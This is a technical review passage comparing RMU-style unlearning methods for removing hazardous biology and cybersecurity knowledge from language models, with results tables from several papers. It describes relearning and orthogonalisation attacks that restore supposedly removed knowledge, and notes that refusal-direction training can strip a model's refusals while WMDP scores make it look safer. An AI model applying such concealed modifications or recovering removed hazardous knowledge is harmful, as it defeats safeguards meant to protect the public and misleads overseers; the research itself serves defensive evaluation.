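RMU's target c·u contains nothing of the original activation, so erasing the old content lowers the loss. With a random steering vector, it doesn't. The target becomes the original activation plus c·u, and the forget loss is

E‖h(x_F) − (h_frozen(x_F) + c·u)‖²

Before training, this loss is c² for every text, regardless of the activation norm. Adding c·u to the old activation brings the loss to zero, and erasing any of the old activation would then raise it. If RMU must erase the old activation to make a model forget, the model should forget less with this version.

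In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two at layer 7 with the usual 500 training steps. They tuned the length of the added vector but left RMU's coefficient at 6.5. The WMDP column averages the biology and cybersecurity results.

| Model | Method | WMDP | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 26.5 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | Added random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 |
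| Mistral-7B | Original | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 26.6 | 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Added random vector | 25.5 | 53.6 |

Both methods reduce WMDP accuracy to about the level of guessing, so a loss that rewards erasure has no visible advantage here. On Mistral-7B, the added vector lowers MMLU accuracy by another 3.8 points, perhaps because it was longer than RMU's target.

If the old activation is still there, the change should be easy to undo. Dang and colleagues tested this with orthogonalisation, an edit that removes the average difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original's. Biology accuracy on Zephyr-7B rose from 26.8 to 62.8, against 63.9 in the original model. This attack requires the original model, so anyone able to run it has no use for it, but it shows that the knowledge was intact. Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set, which doesn't require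 the original model, raised accuracy to 59.0.

The added vector has to stay the same throughout training. With a fixed vector, WMDP accuracy fell to 26.5. With a new random vector at every step, accuracy stayed at 53.1, and the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original ones. Dang and colleagues explain that successive updates push in nearly perpendicular directions and cancel out. A more direct explanation is that a squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, which is the original activation if the random directions average to zero.

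Redrawing RMU's all-positive vector at every step should still make the model forget, because the average of many such vectors is 87% as long as a single one.

With the fixed vector, the cosine between the new and old activations was 0.11. Adding a perpendicular vector nine times as long as the old activation would give the same cosine without erasing anything.

Like RMU's target, the additive target needs a larger coefficient at deeper layers. Dang and colleagues used coefficients between 14 and 24 at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and similar models, but 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. Even with these larger coefficients, the random vector left WMDP accuracy at 29.9 at layer 15 and 47.9 at layer 30.

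### Directions that carry a meaning

Since the random direction matters so little for forgetting, a developer could choose one that also does something else. To find such a direction, Dang and colleagues collected two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the answers are true or false. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the two sets by their activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, replace u in the additive loss.

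The forget set still consists of biology papers and hacking code, but training changed the models' behaviour on very different text. The last two columns give the scores after training with the chosen direction.

| Direction | Model | Behaviour measured (%) | Original | Random direction | Chosen direction | WMDP | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Zephyr-7B | Right answers on TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
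| Refusal | Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 31.8 | 62.5 |
| Country to capital | Mistral-7B | Capitals given without being asked for | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 | 26.6 | 55.9 |
| English to Vietnamese | Zephyr-7B | Continuations containing Vietnamese | 0 | 0 | 62 | 25.5 | 51.4 |
| Worked examples | Qwen2.5-7B | School maths problems solved | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 58.7 |

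The Llama-3-8B result shows that WMDP and MMLU alone can miss severe side effects. The model refused every harmless request in the test, yet its MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 62.5, so on those two benchmarks it would look like a fairly successful case of unlearning. The retain set was Wikitext, which probably did little to preserve the model's activations on chat requests.

The maths result on Qwen2.5-7B came at a much higher price. MMLU fell by 13 points, and WMDP only fell from 64.4 to 41.6.

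Using a meaningful direction instead of a random one doesn't improve forgetting at layer 7. When Dang and colleagues used the truthfulness direction in ordinary RMU on Zephyr-7B, WMDP accuracy was 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the random direction. Both are close to guessing, and MMLU was 1.5 points lower with the truthfulness direction. A meaningful direction may help at layer 30, where the truthfulness direction lowered WMDP accuracy to 32.0 and the random one only to 47.9 with the same coefficient, though each was run only once.

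The side behaviours don't depend on unlearning. Adding the truthfulness vector to the activations while the model runs, without any training, also made answers more truthful. But WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together, so the forgetting wasn't selective. The direction therefore produces the side behaviour, and training with a retain loss limits forgetting to the forget set.

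Dang and colleagues also tried to suppress behaviours by removing a direction w. Their target is h_frozen − c·⟨h_frozen, w⟩·w, where ⟨h_frozen, w⟩ is the component of the activation along w. Exact removal requires c = 1, but they used c = 50 for truthfulness on Zephyr-7B. At that value, the component changes sign and becomes 49 times as large. The term "ablation" is therefore misleading, because the method in effect adds a long vector to the activation.

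This also explains why their ablation with a random direction left WMDP accuracy at 50.2. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of the activation's norm, so multiplying that component by 50 gives a vector shorter than the activation.

The method, when used with the refusal direction, cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9% while lowering its WMDP accuracy from 58.7 to 38.4. A developer could therefore remove a model's refusal behavior while appearing to make the model safer through unlearning.

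Meaningful directions gave mixed results against fine-tuning on five texts. Biology accuracy recovered to only 25.3 with the truthfulness direction and 29.1 with a sentiment direction, compared with 59.0 with the random direction. But orthogonalisation restored accuracy to at least 62.5 in every case, so the knowledge was still in the weights and the short fine-tuning run had failed to recover it.

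### Weighting the features

A random vector changes nearly all entries of an activation, including those that matter for ordinary text. SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is meant to concentrate the change on entries that are more active on the forget set. Its target is

c·(V ⊙ I)

where V is a random vector of +1s and −1s, I is a list of importance weights between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The best of three formulas for the weights was log(1 + v_f/(v_r + ε)), divided by its largest value. Here v_f and v_r are the average activations on the forget and retain sets, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

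SRMU's loss is less selective than this description suggests. An entry with an importance of 0 has a target of 0, so the loss pushes unimportant entries towards zero instead of preserving their original values. Using the original activation plus c·(V ⊙ I) as the target would match the stated aim better.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* compares SRMU with RMU and Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B, using either Wikitext or text from the same field as the forget set as the retain set. The same-field retain set shares about 21% of its words with the forget set for biology and 28% for cybersecurity.

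| Retain set | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Wikitext | RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Wikitext | Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| Wikitext | SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| Same field | RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Same field | Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| Same field | SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU scores within about two points of RMU on every test, and two runs of RMU can differ by that much. With the same-field retain set, SRMU scores ten points lower than RMU on biology without losing more on MMLU. This is SRMU's best result, but the unlearned model still keeps a third of the original model's accuracy above random guessing. On cybersecurity, SRMU does no better than Adaptive RMU.

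Replacing the vector of +1s and −1s with one whose entries are drawn from [0,1), as in RMU, had almost no effect, changing average WMDP accuracy from 27.2 to 27.6 and MMLU from 57.1 to 56.7.

Dropping the importance weights had a larger effect, lowering WMDP accuracy to 25.0 and MMLU to 51.7. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection* treats this as evidence that the weights protect general ability. But dropping them also lengthens the target unless c is lowered to match, because V has length 64 and weights of at most 1 can only shorten it. A longer target also produces more forgetting and more damage. A fairer test would compare weighted and unweighted targets of equal length.

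All these component tests used Wikitext, so they don't explain the gain with the same-field retain set. The paper also doesn't test whether retraining restores the knowledge.

In another of its runs, which used a target of zero, WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.9 and MMLU at 58.4, so pushing activations towards zero caused almost no forgetting. This fits the view that RMU works by adding a long vector, although the run doesn't show how far the activations shrank.

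### Leaving out the main directions

Minor-component unlearning selects directions by how much the activations vary along them. Before training, it finds the average direction of the forget-set activations and the directions in which they vary most, called principal components. An operation P removes these K directions from an activation, and the forget loss becomes

E‖P(h(x_F)) − c·u‖²

The loss then does not constrain the activation along the removed directions, but weight changes can still move it along them as a side effect.

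*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* bases this method on measurements in Llama-3.1-8B. Several unlearning methods, including RMU, changed activations mostly along the main directions, and fine-tuning often reversed over 90% of the change there. It reversed much less along the minor ones. A simplified theory predicts that after T steps of fine-tuning, the share of the change reversed along direction k is about

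1 − exp(−a·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it would have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The theory assumes that the network responds linearly to small weight changes and that the attacker's texts have the same main directions as the forget set.

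To test resistance, the researchers unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They did this for two parts of WMDP and for Years, which has questions about the dates of 20th-century events. They also combined the projection with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which filters the main directions out of each weight update.

The same additions were also made to MLP Breaking, a loss that makes each MLP's output perpendicular to its original output and uses no random vector. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after retraining.

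| Loss | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + projection | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + projection | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
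| MLP Breaking + projection | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + projection | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The projection alone lowers RMU's accuracy after retraining by only about one point on WMDP. It lowers accuracy by nine points on Years, but also reduces MMLU from 56.8 to 52.0. Combined with CIR, it lowers RMU's WMDP scores after retraining by another seven or eight points.

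This protection does not depend on a random target. CIR lowers WMDP scores after retraining by 19 and 29 points with MLP Breaking, but by 4 and 2 with RMU. With both additions, MLP Breaking also ends up with lower scores than RMU on all three sets. A developer who wanted resistance to retraining would therefore do better to use the additions without the random vector.

CIR helps RMU mainly by reducing side effects. RMU alone lowered MMLU from 65.1 to 52.8 in the cybersecurity run and to 45.5 in the biology run. With CIR, the scores were 64.1 and 63.7, respectively. RMU usually lowers MMLU by only one to three points, so the large drops without CIR suggest that the plain RMU baseline was poorly tuned.

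A control experiment supports the focus on main directions. With MLP Breaking and CIR on the cybersecurity set, removing the top 32 directions gave 31.6 after retraining. Removing 32 less important directions gave 36.9, and removing 32 random ones gave 37.6, about the same as removing none.

The test sets are small, though. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions and the biology set has 144, so the held-out fifths contain only about 41 and 29 questions. One biology question is worth about 3.5 points, which is as much as the projection gained on biology with MLP Breaking and CIR. The researchers also chose K partly for low accuracy after retraining, which is the same score they report.

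### Letting training set the retain weight

Atil and colleagues, who criticised the fixed retain weight, adjust α automatically during training and tested their method beside Adaptive RMU.

Training can't learn the retain weight α by minimising the total loss alone. The retain loss is never negative, so lowering α never raises the total, and α would shrink towards zero. An automatic rule needs a second criterion, and a common one in constrained optimisation is a limit on the retain loss. α rises while the loss is above the limit and falls while it is below. Someone still has to choose the limit, but a limit on acceptable damage is easier to interpret than a weight of 1,200.

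The variant also has a direction-only forget loss, so a difference from Adaptive RMU could come from either that loss or the rule for balancing forgetting and retention. Adding the rule to both ordinary RMU and Adaptive RMU would separate the two effects. The rule should also work with losses that have no random vector, because it concerns only the balance between forgetting and retention.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

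Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) prepares a model for retraining by making it forget even when something disturbs its weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the problem as

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ·L_retain(θ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and δ for a disturbance of length at most ρ. Finding the worst disturbance exactly would be too expensive, so each training step approximates it:

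1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises this loss fastest.
3. Compute the forget gradient again at the disturbed weights.
4. Return to the original weights, and update them with the new forget gradient and the ordinary retain gradient.

To a first approximation, this adds ρ·‖∇L_forget‖ to the loss, which pushes training toward weights around which the forget loss is flat. It requires one extra gradient computation per step.

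Fan and colleagues added SAM to RMU and to two losses computed from the model's output, GradDiff and NPO. NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats forget-set text as a rejected answer. The table gives Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy, converted from their scores. The columns for 20 and 60 texts show accuracy after one pass of retraining on that many texts from the forget set.

| Loss | MMLU | Before retraining | 20 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three passes |
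| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU + SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |

SAM helps RMU least, lowering accuracy after retraining by 3 to 5 points, compared with 8 to 22 points for the other two losses. But RMU preserves more general knowledge, with MMLU scores 11 to 15 points higher than theirs.

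*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that adding SAM to RMU had a similarly small effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy after retraining went from 54.6 to 53.5 on cybersecurity, from 49.8 to 49.0 on biology and from 64.3 to 65.6 on Years. Adding SAM to CIR lowered retrained biology accuracy more, from 47.6 to 33.0, but MMLU fell from 63.7 to 57.2.

Fan and colleagues attribute the weak effect to RMU training only three layers, since an attacker can retrain all 32. They found that disturbing layers 1 to 7 gave more resistance than disturbing only layers 5 to 7. The results in the table are for the wider version, so even that version gains no more than five points. Both versions trained only layers 5 to 7, so the experiment doesn't show what training more layers would do.

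Disturbing the layers above the target leaves RMU's forget loss unchanged, so no choice of disturbed layers lets SAM prepare RMU for an attacker who trains those upper layers to read the altered activations. A loss computed from the model's output does depend on the upper layers, which may be why SAM works better with NPO and GradDiff.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, replace the small disturbance with a real rehearsal. Their method, update-matched unlearning, starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. A copy of it relearns the forgotten answers, and the program records the change in its weights, Δ_k, after several numbers of steps k. It then adds each recorded change to the model in training and minimises the average over k of

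L_forget(θ + Δ_k) + λ·L_match(θ + Δ_k)

L_forget can be any base method's forget loss, as long as that loss can be evaluated on the changed weights. Li and colleagues give RMU's loss as an example. L_match compares predictions on the retain set with those of a frozen reference model that has received the same change Δ_k.

This matched reference addresses a weakness in many tests of resistance. A model that has become bad at learning anything will also be slow to relearn hazardous knowledge. If the reference stays as it was before the rehearsal, L_match penalizes every useful effect of fine-tuning and trains the model to resist it. When both models receive the same change, its ordinary effects cancel out.

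Across four base methods on two benchmarks, TOFU and FaithUn, the method lowered relearning by 30.4 points on average when the retraining texts came from the forget set, and by 9.9 points when they were harmless. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. (The paper's introduction gives 28.8 points and three base methods for the first result.)

With the unchanged reference, relearning was about as low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below the base method's. So the rehearsal produces the resistance to relearning, and the matched reference preserves the ability to learn new tasks.

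The rehearsal doesn't need a random vector. An average over several base methods doesn't show how much RMU would benefit. RMU would also fail to account for later layers, as it would with SAM.

### Forgetting in stages

Layered unlearning divides the forget set into parts and removes them one after another. With three parts, A, B and C, the first stage forgets A while treating B and C as text to retain. The second forgets A and B while retaining C, and the third forgets all three. Each stage also uses the ordinary retain set and can apply any unlearning method.

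Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspect that ordinary unlearning builds a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so retraining on a few of the texts disables it for all of them. In the staged version, the model first has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, which should create a mechanism specific to A that survives retraining on B.

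The first tests of layered unlearning used neither language models nor misdirection. In a simple classification task, ordinary unlearning lowered accuracy on A to 2%, and retraining on B brought it back to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining brought it back only to 30%. The protection didn't work in reverse, since retraining on A restored B to 96%. In a tiny transformer trained on sequences of three symbols, layered unlearning protected each part against retraining on the other. Retraining on one part restored the other to about 52%, compared with 77% after ordinary unlearning and 91% in the original model.

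With RMU on Zephyr-7B, staging again gave protection in only one direction. Retraining on B restored knowledge from C but not from A, while an attacker with texts from A could recover more of the other parts. Staging also helped SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, but the effect was weaker and differed less between the two directions. So staging can work without misdirection, but unlike SAM, it helps RMU more than it helps the output-based loss.

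A developer can best protect the most dangerous material by putting it in the first part, but this works only if the attacker lacks similar texts. The WMDP biology forget set consists of published papers, so an attacker could probably find material that covers every part.

The protection also depends on how the attacker retrains the model. Qian and colleagues found that retraining on raw text restored more knowledge than retraining on multiple-choice questions. For ordinary RMU, using raw text instead raised recovered accuracy by about 5 points on average. For the layered version, it raised recovered accuracy by 10 points when the attacker retrained on later parts to recover earlier ones, the direction in which layering had given the most protection.

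## Sensitivity to coefficients, retain weight and retain data

Most RMU variants, like the original method, require choosing the length of the target, the retain weight α and the retain set. These settings differ so much between papers that they can affect results more than the method does.

### How each setting moves the balance

As with the retain penalty at deeper layers, suppose in a simplified model that a change to forget-set activations also changes retain-set activations, at a fraction p of its strength. The loss is then lowest when training adds s = 1/(1 + αp²) times the random target c·u. Forget-set activations therefore move by c/(1 + αp²), and retain-set activations move by p times that distance.

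In this model, raising c or lowering α increases both movements in the same proportion, so either change only moves the result along a single trade-off between forgetting and side effects. The scaling factor β acts like c.

The retain data also affect the leak p. The table gives the share s for several combinations of leak and retain weight. The leak values are illustrative, not measured.

| Leak p | α = 5 | α = 100 | α = 1200 |
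| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| 3% | 100% | 92% | 48% |
| 10% | 95% | 50% | 8% |
| 30% | 69% | 10% | 1% |

A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without its retain weight. At a leak of 10%, the same c moves forget-set activations about 12 times as far with α = 5 as with α = 1200.

In real training, the leak isn't fixed, because the trained layers can learn to separate the two kinds of text, and a higher α pushes them harder to do so. Raising c and α together might therefore work better than changing either alone. WMDP accuracy also levels off near 25%, the score for guessing, even if the activations move further. Beyond that point, a longer target can keep lowering MMLU accuracy without removing any more knowledge that WMDP can detect.

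### The sweep of c

As Dang and colleagues raised c on Zephyr-7B, average WMDP accuracy fell faster and tended to end lower, but MMLU accuracy also dropped significantly.

The simplified model predicts this for a change in c alone. The sweep doesn't show whether a larger α would have protected MMLU at the higher coefficients, but it suggests that using the smallest c that brings WMDP accuracy close to random guessing is a sensible tuning rule.

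### How far the chosen values differ

Researchers have used very different target lengths even at the same layer, as the next table shows for layer 7. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) does not name a layer for its Llama-3-8B runs, but it uses the defaults for unlisted settings, which for RMU would mean layer 7.

| Source | Model | Knowledge to remove | Setting |
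| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Biology and cybersecurity | c = 6.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | Biology and cybersecurity | c = 300 |
| Dang and colleagues, later paper | Mistral-7B | Biology and cybersecurity | c = 6.5 |
| Dang and colleagues, later paper | Llama-3-8B | Biology and cybersecurity | c = 20 |
| Diamant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Biology | c = 30 |
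| Diamant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Cybersecurity | c = 100 |
| Turani and colleagues | Llama models | Invented authors | c = 2 |
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Biology and cybersecurity | β = 5 |
| Dang and colleagues, later paper | Zephyr-7B | Biology and cybersecurity | β = 3 |

Some of this variation probably comes from the models, whose activation norms can differ even at the same layer.

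Deeper target layers also tend to need larger coefficients. Li and colleagues used c = 300 at layer 15 for Yi-34B, but they changed both the model and the layer, so the two effects can't be separated.

The evidence that different subjects need different coefficients is weaker. Diamant and colleagues chose 30 for biology and 100 for cybersecurity on the same model, but they also used a learning rate ten times as high for cybersecurity (0.0001 instead of 0.00001). A higher learning rate lets the activations get closer to a long target in the same number of steps, so the difference in coefficients may have little to do with the subjects. Li and colleagues used a single coefficient for both subjects on Zephyr-7B.

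The remaining differences come from how researchers searched for coefficients and how much general performance they were willing to lose. The model, layer and subjects were the same for β = 5 and β = 3. On Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues tried coefficients of 5, 10, 30, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 with two learning rates. They looked for the largest drop in WMDP score with the smallest drop in MMLU score, but gave no formula for weighing the two.

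Their chosen settings did severe damage. Biology accuracy fell from 69.1 to 25.0, and MMLU fell from 60.1 to 40.2. In the separate cybersecurity run, cybersecurity accuracy fell from 44.4 to 26.6, and MMLU fell to 23.0, which is no better than guessing. Llama-3-8B can lose much less, since the later paper by Dang and colleagues reports an MMLU score of 60.3 and an average WMDP score of 31.4 with c = 20.

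The retain weight may explain much of the gap. Diamant and colleagues used α = 5, while Li and colleagues used values from 350 to 1,600. Diamant and colleagues call α the "intervention strength", but if it is the α in RMU's loss, the penalty on side effects was 240 times smaller than in the standard Zephyr-7B run. Their own Zephyr-7B results support this explanation only loosely, because the model is different. With the weights that RMU's creators had published, MMLU fell only from 58.7 to 57.6. A reader who saw only the Llama-3-8B scores would conclude that RMU destroys general knowledge, which the Zephyr-7B scores contradict.

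Such differences are one reason why Atil and colleagues let the training procedure adjust α.

### Retain texts from the same field

Wikitext does little as a retain set to protect harmless knowledge close to the subject being unlearned, because it has little in common with virology papers or hacking code. An obvious remedy is to use ordinary biology papers and code instead. Dang and colleagues tried this with Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B, replacing Wikitext with the biology and cybersecurity retain texts released with WMDP. They left the other settings unchanged, including β = 5 and α = 1200.

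| Target layer | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 42.7 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 42.0 | 57.4 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 40.1 | 57.9 |
| 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| 9 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |
| 11 | 62.0 | 41.3 | 57.1 |
| 12 | 63.0 | 41.7 | 58.0 |
| 13–31 | 63.3 to 64.6 | 42.8 to 44.5 | 57.5 to 58.4 |

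At 26 of the 29 layers, biology accuracy stayed within two points of the original. With Wikitext as the retain data, the same settings at layer 7 had lowered biology accuracy to 23.7.

Unlearning removed both biology and cybersecurity knowledge only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU fell to about 30, erasing roughly 85% of the model's lead over random guessing. At layer 8, part of the hazardous knowledge remained, and MMLU still fell by 20 points. Layer 7 was the only partial success. Cybersecurity accuracy fell by about ten points there with almost no loss on MMLU, but biology knowledge remained.

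The simplified model may explain why nothing happened at so many layers. If a change to activations on virology papers also appears on other biology papers at 30% of its strength, then with α = 1200 the forget-set activations shift by only about 1% of the target. A larger shift would increase the total loss, so training leaves the model almost unchanged.

The collapses at layers 6 and 10 are harder to explain. The new retain set may have left general text unprotected. The retain loss now covered only biology papers and code, so it would not have risen if a change had spread to history or law questions. But the retain loss had the same gap at the layers where MMLU stayed intact. Those two runs may also have just gone badly.

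### Does overlapping vocabulary explain the failure?

Dang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to text shared by the retain and forget sets. Both sets came from the same sources, PubMed and GitHub. To measure the overlap, they drew 1,000 random documents from each set and calculated the fraction of a retain document's tokens that also appear in a forget document, averaged over the forget documents. They did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

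| Subject | Single tokens | Pairs of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 27.5% | 12.3% |

They call these scores high but give no score for Wikitext. Any two English texts share words such as "the" and "of", so without a Wikitext score for comparison, it is unclear how much of the overlap comes from the subject.

Cybersecurity has more overlap, especially in pairs of tokens, so the scores also wrongly predict that it would be harder to forget than biology. At layer 7, the model partly forgot cybersecurity but not biology. At layer 8, its accuracy above chance fell by about half on cybersecurity and about a third on biology.

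Retain data that resemble the forget set probably do make unlearning harder, since Li and colleagues saw the same effect with ordinary RMU. But the loss depends on how similarly the trained layers represent the two sets of text, which counting shared words only roughly estimates. A more direct test would measure how much a change to the target layer's activations on forget-set text also changes its activations on each candidate retain set.

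The experiment also doesn't rule out using Adaptive RMU with related retain texts, because Dang and colleagues kept settings that suited Wikitext, and a larger leak needs a smaller α. At a leak of 30%, lowering α from 1200 to 5 would give forget-set activations 69% of the target instead of 1%. Activations on related biology texts would then move by about a fifth of the target's length, so the model would lose some of the knowledge the new retain set was meant to protect.

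Results from other groups suggest that the settings matter. In the paper that introduced SRMU, Adaptive RMU with retain texts from the same field reduced biology accuracy to about 49, which is only partial forgetting and very different from the layer 7 result above. *Forget What Comes Next* also used retain texts from the same field, and for biology it tuned RMU's retain weight over 1, 10, 100 and 1,200 instead of using the published value.

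### When tuning reverses a ranking

If a method's result depends this much on its settings, a comparison between two methods can depend on them too. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. They tried to remove knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits from multimodal models, which take images as well as text.

One study compared RMU with KL Min on LLaVA-1.5-7B. KL Min lowers the probability of the unwanted answers and penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set. The score was average performance on the retain set minus average performance on the forget set, using images and question wordings not seen in training.

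With a learning rate of 0.00001 for both methods, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to have no effect. With a learning rate of 0.00005, KL Min performed much better than RMU. A paper that tested only one of these settings could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the setting.

Chew and colleagues then tuned each of nine methods separately, using only the training examples to choose settings. The averages below are of their six test scores for each set. A good method has a low forget score and a high retain score.

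| Model | Method | Forget | Retain | Difference | Rank out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.9 | 5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | KL Min | 23.6 | 57.6 | 34.0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RMU | 38.0 | 69.4 | 31.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | KL Min | 70.9 | 71.5 | 0.6 | 7 |

After separate tuning, KL Min performed better on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the order was reversed on Qwen3-VL-8B. A ranking from one model may therefore not hold on another, even after tuning.

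The results also depend on the kind of question. Half of the scores come from questions with an image and half from questions that name the person or object in words. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU's difference is about 37 points on the image questions and KL Min's is about 16. On the text questions, RMU's is slightly below zero and KL Min's is about 52. RMU stopped the model from using the images but left most of the model's text knowledge intact.

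The hyperparameter search for RMU was fairly narrow, covering four learning rates and coefficients of 20, 100 and 300, always at layer 7. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the coefficients were compared at a learning rate of 0.00001, but the final model used 0.00005. The best coefficient could easily differ between those two rates, so a joint search over coefficients and learning rates might have improved RMU's score.

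These results come from multimodal models with LoRA adapters (small trainable add-ons) and a single random seed. Chew and colleagues think that multimodal unlearning is more sensitive to settings than text-only unlearning. The size of the reversal may not carry over to WMDP, but the Llama-3-8B results show that text-only RMU is also sensitive. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also lists differences in hyperparameter selection among the obstacles to controlled comparison.

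### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single run gives one point on a method's trade-off between forgetting and retention, so *Forget What Comes Next* compares each method's Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting of the same method beats on both measures. The full comparison covers seven methods and about 2,400 settings, and took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors.

The paper summarises each frontier by the area under it. It rescales forgetting so that 0 is the original model and 1 is the target level, and expresses retained ability as a fraction of the original model's ability. For WMDP and MMLU, it counts only accuracy above guessing. An area of 1 means the method reaches the target without any loss of retained ability.

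The layer 7 results for Zephyr-7B show why one run per method isn't enough. On biology, RMU achieves 90% of the possible forgetting and keeps 96% of the MMLU lead, while Adaptive RMU achieves all of the forgetting but keeps 91% of the lead. Treating each run as a one-point frontier gives areas of about 0.87 for RMU and 0.91 for Adaptive RMU. This makes Adaptive RMU look better, but RMU with a slightly larger c might match it.

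Comparing methods by their curves still requires choosing how to measure forgetting. In one test, a model had to forget a set of BBC news articles until it matched a model that had never seen them. When forgetting was measured by word-for-word reproduction, RMU kept 68% of the model's utility at that point. Plain gradient ascent, a much cruder method, kept 83%, and the paper's own method, PINT, kept 91%. When forgetting was measured by questions about the articles, every method lost at least a third of the model's utility before reaching that point. The search for RMU on this task covered the coefficient, the learning rate and the retain weight, so poor tuning is less likely to explain its low score than in most comparisons.

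A frontier also favours methods that get more attempts, since it keeps only the best runs. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four equally good settings will look about 2 points better than their average, and the best of 100 about 5 points better. In the test on planted noise, every method had nine runs. Elsewhere the ranges depended on the method, and all methods shared one random seed.

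### A fair test of fixed and adaptive coefficients

No published comparison of RMU and Adaptive RMU gives both methods the same chance. Dang and colleagues, for instance, tuned β but not c.

An equal search could test RMU with coefficients of 2, 3, 5 and 10 times the average activation norm at the target layer, to match β = 2, 3, 5 and 10. The methods would then differ only in whether the target's length varies from text to text. The search would also need to include the same options for retain weights and learning rates for both methods, because the best target length depends on them.

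The methods should then be compared at equal MMLU accuracy. For example, each method could use the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that lose no more than two points on MMLU. Half of the questions could be used to choose settings and the other half to compute the reported scores, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate those scores.

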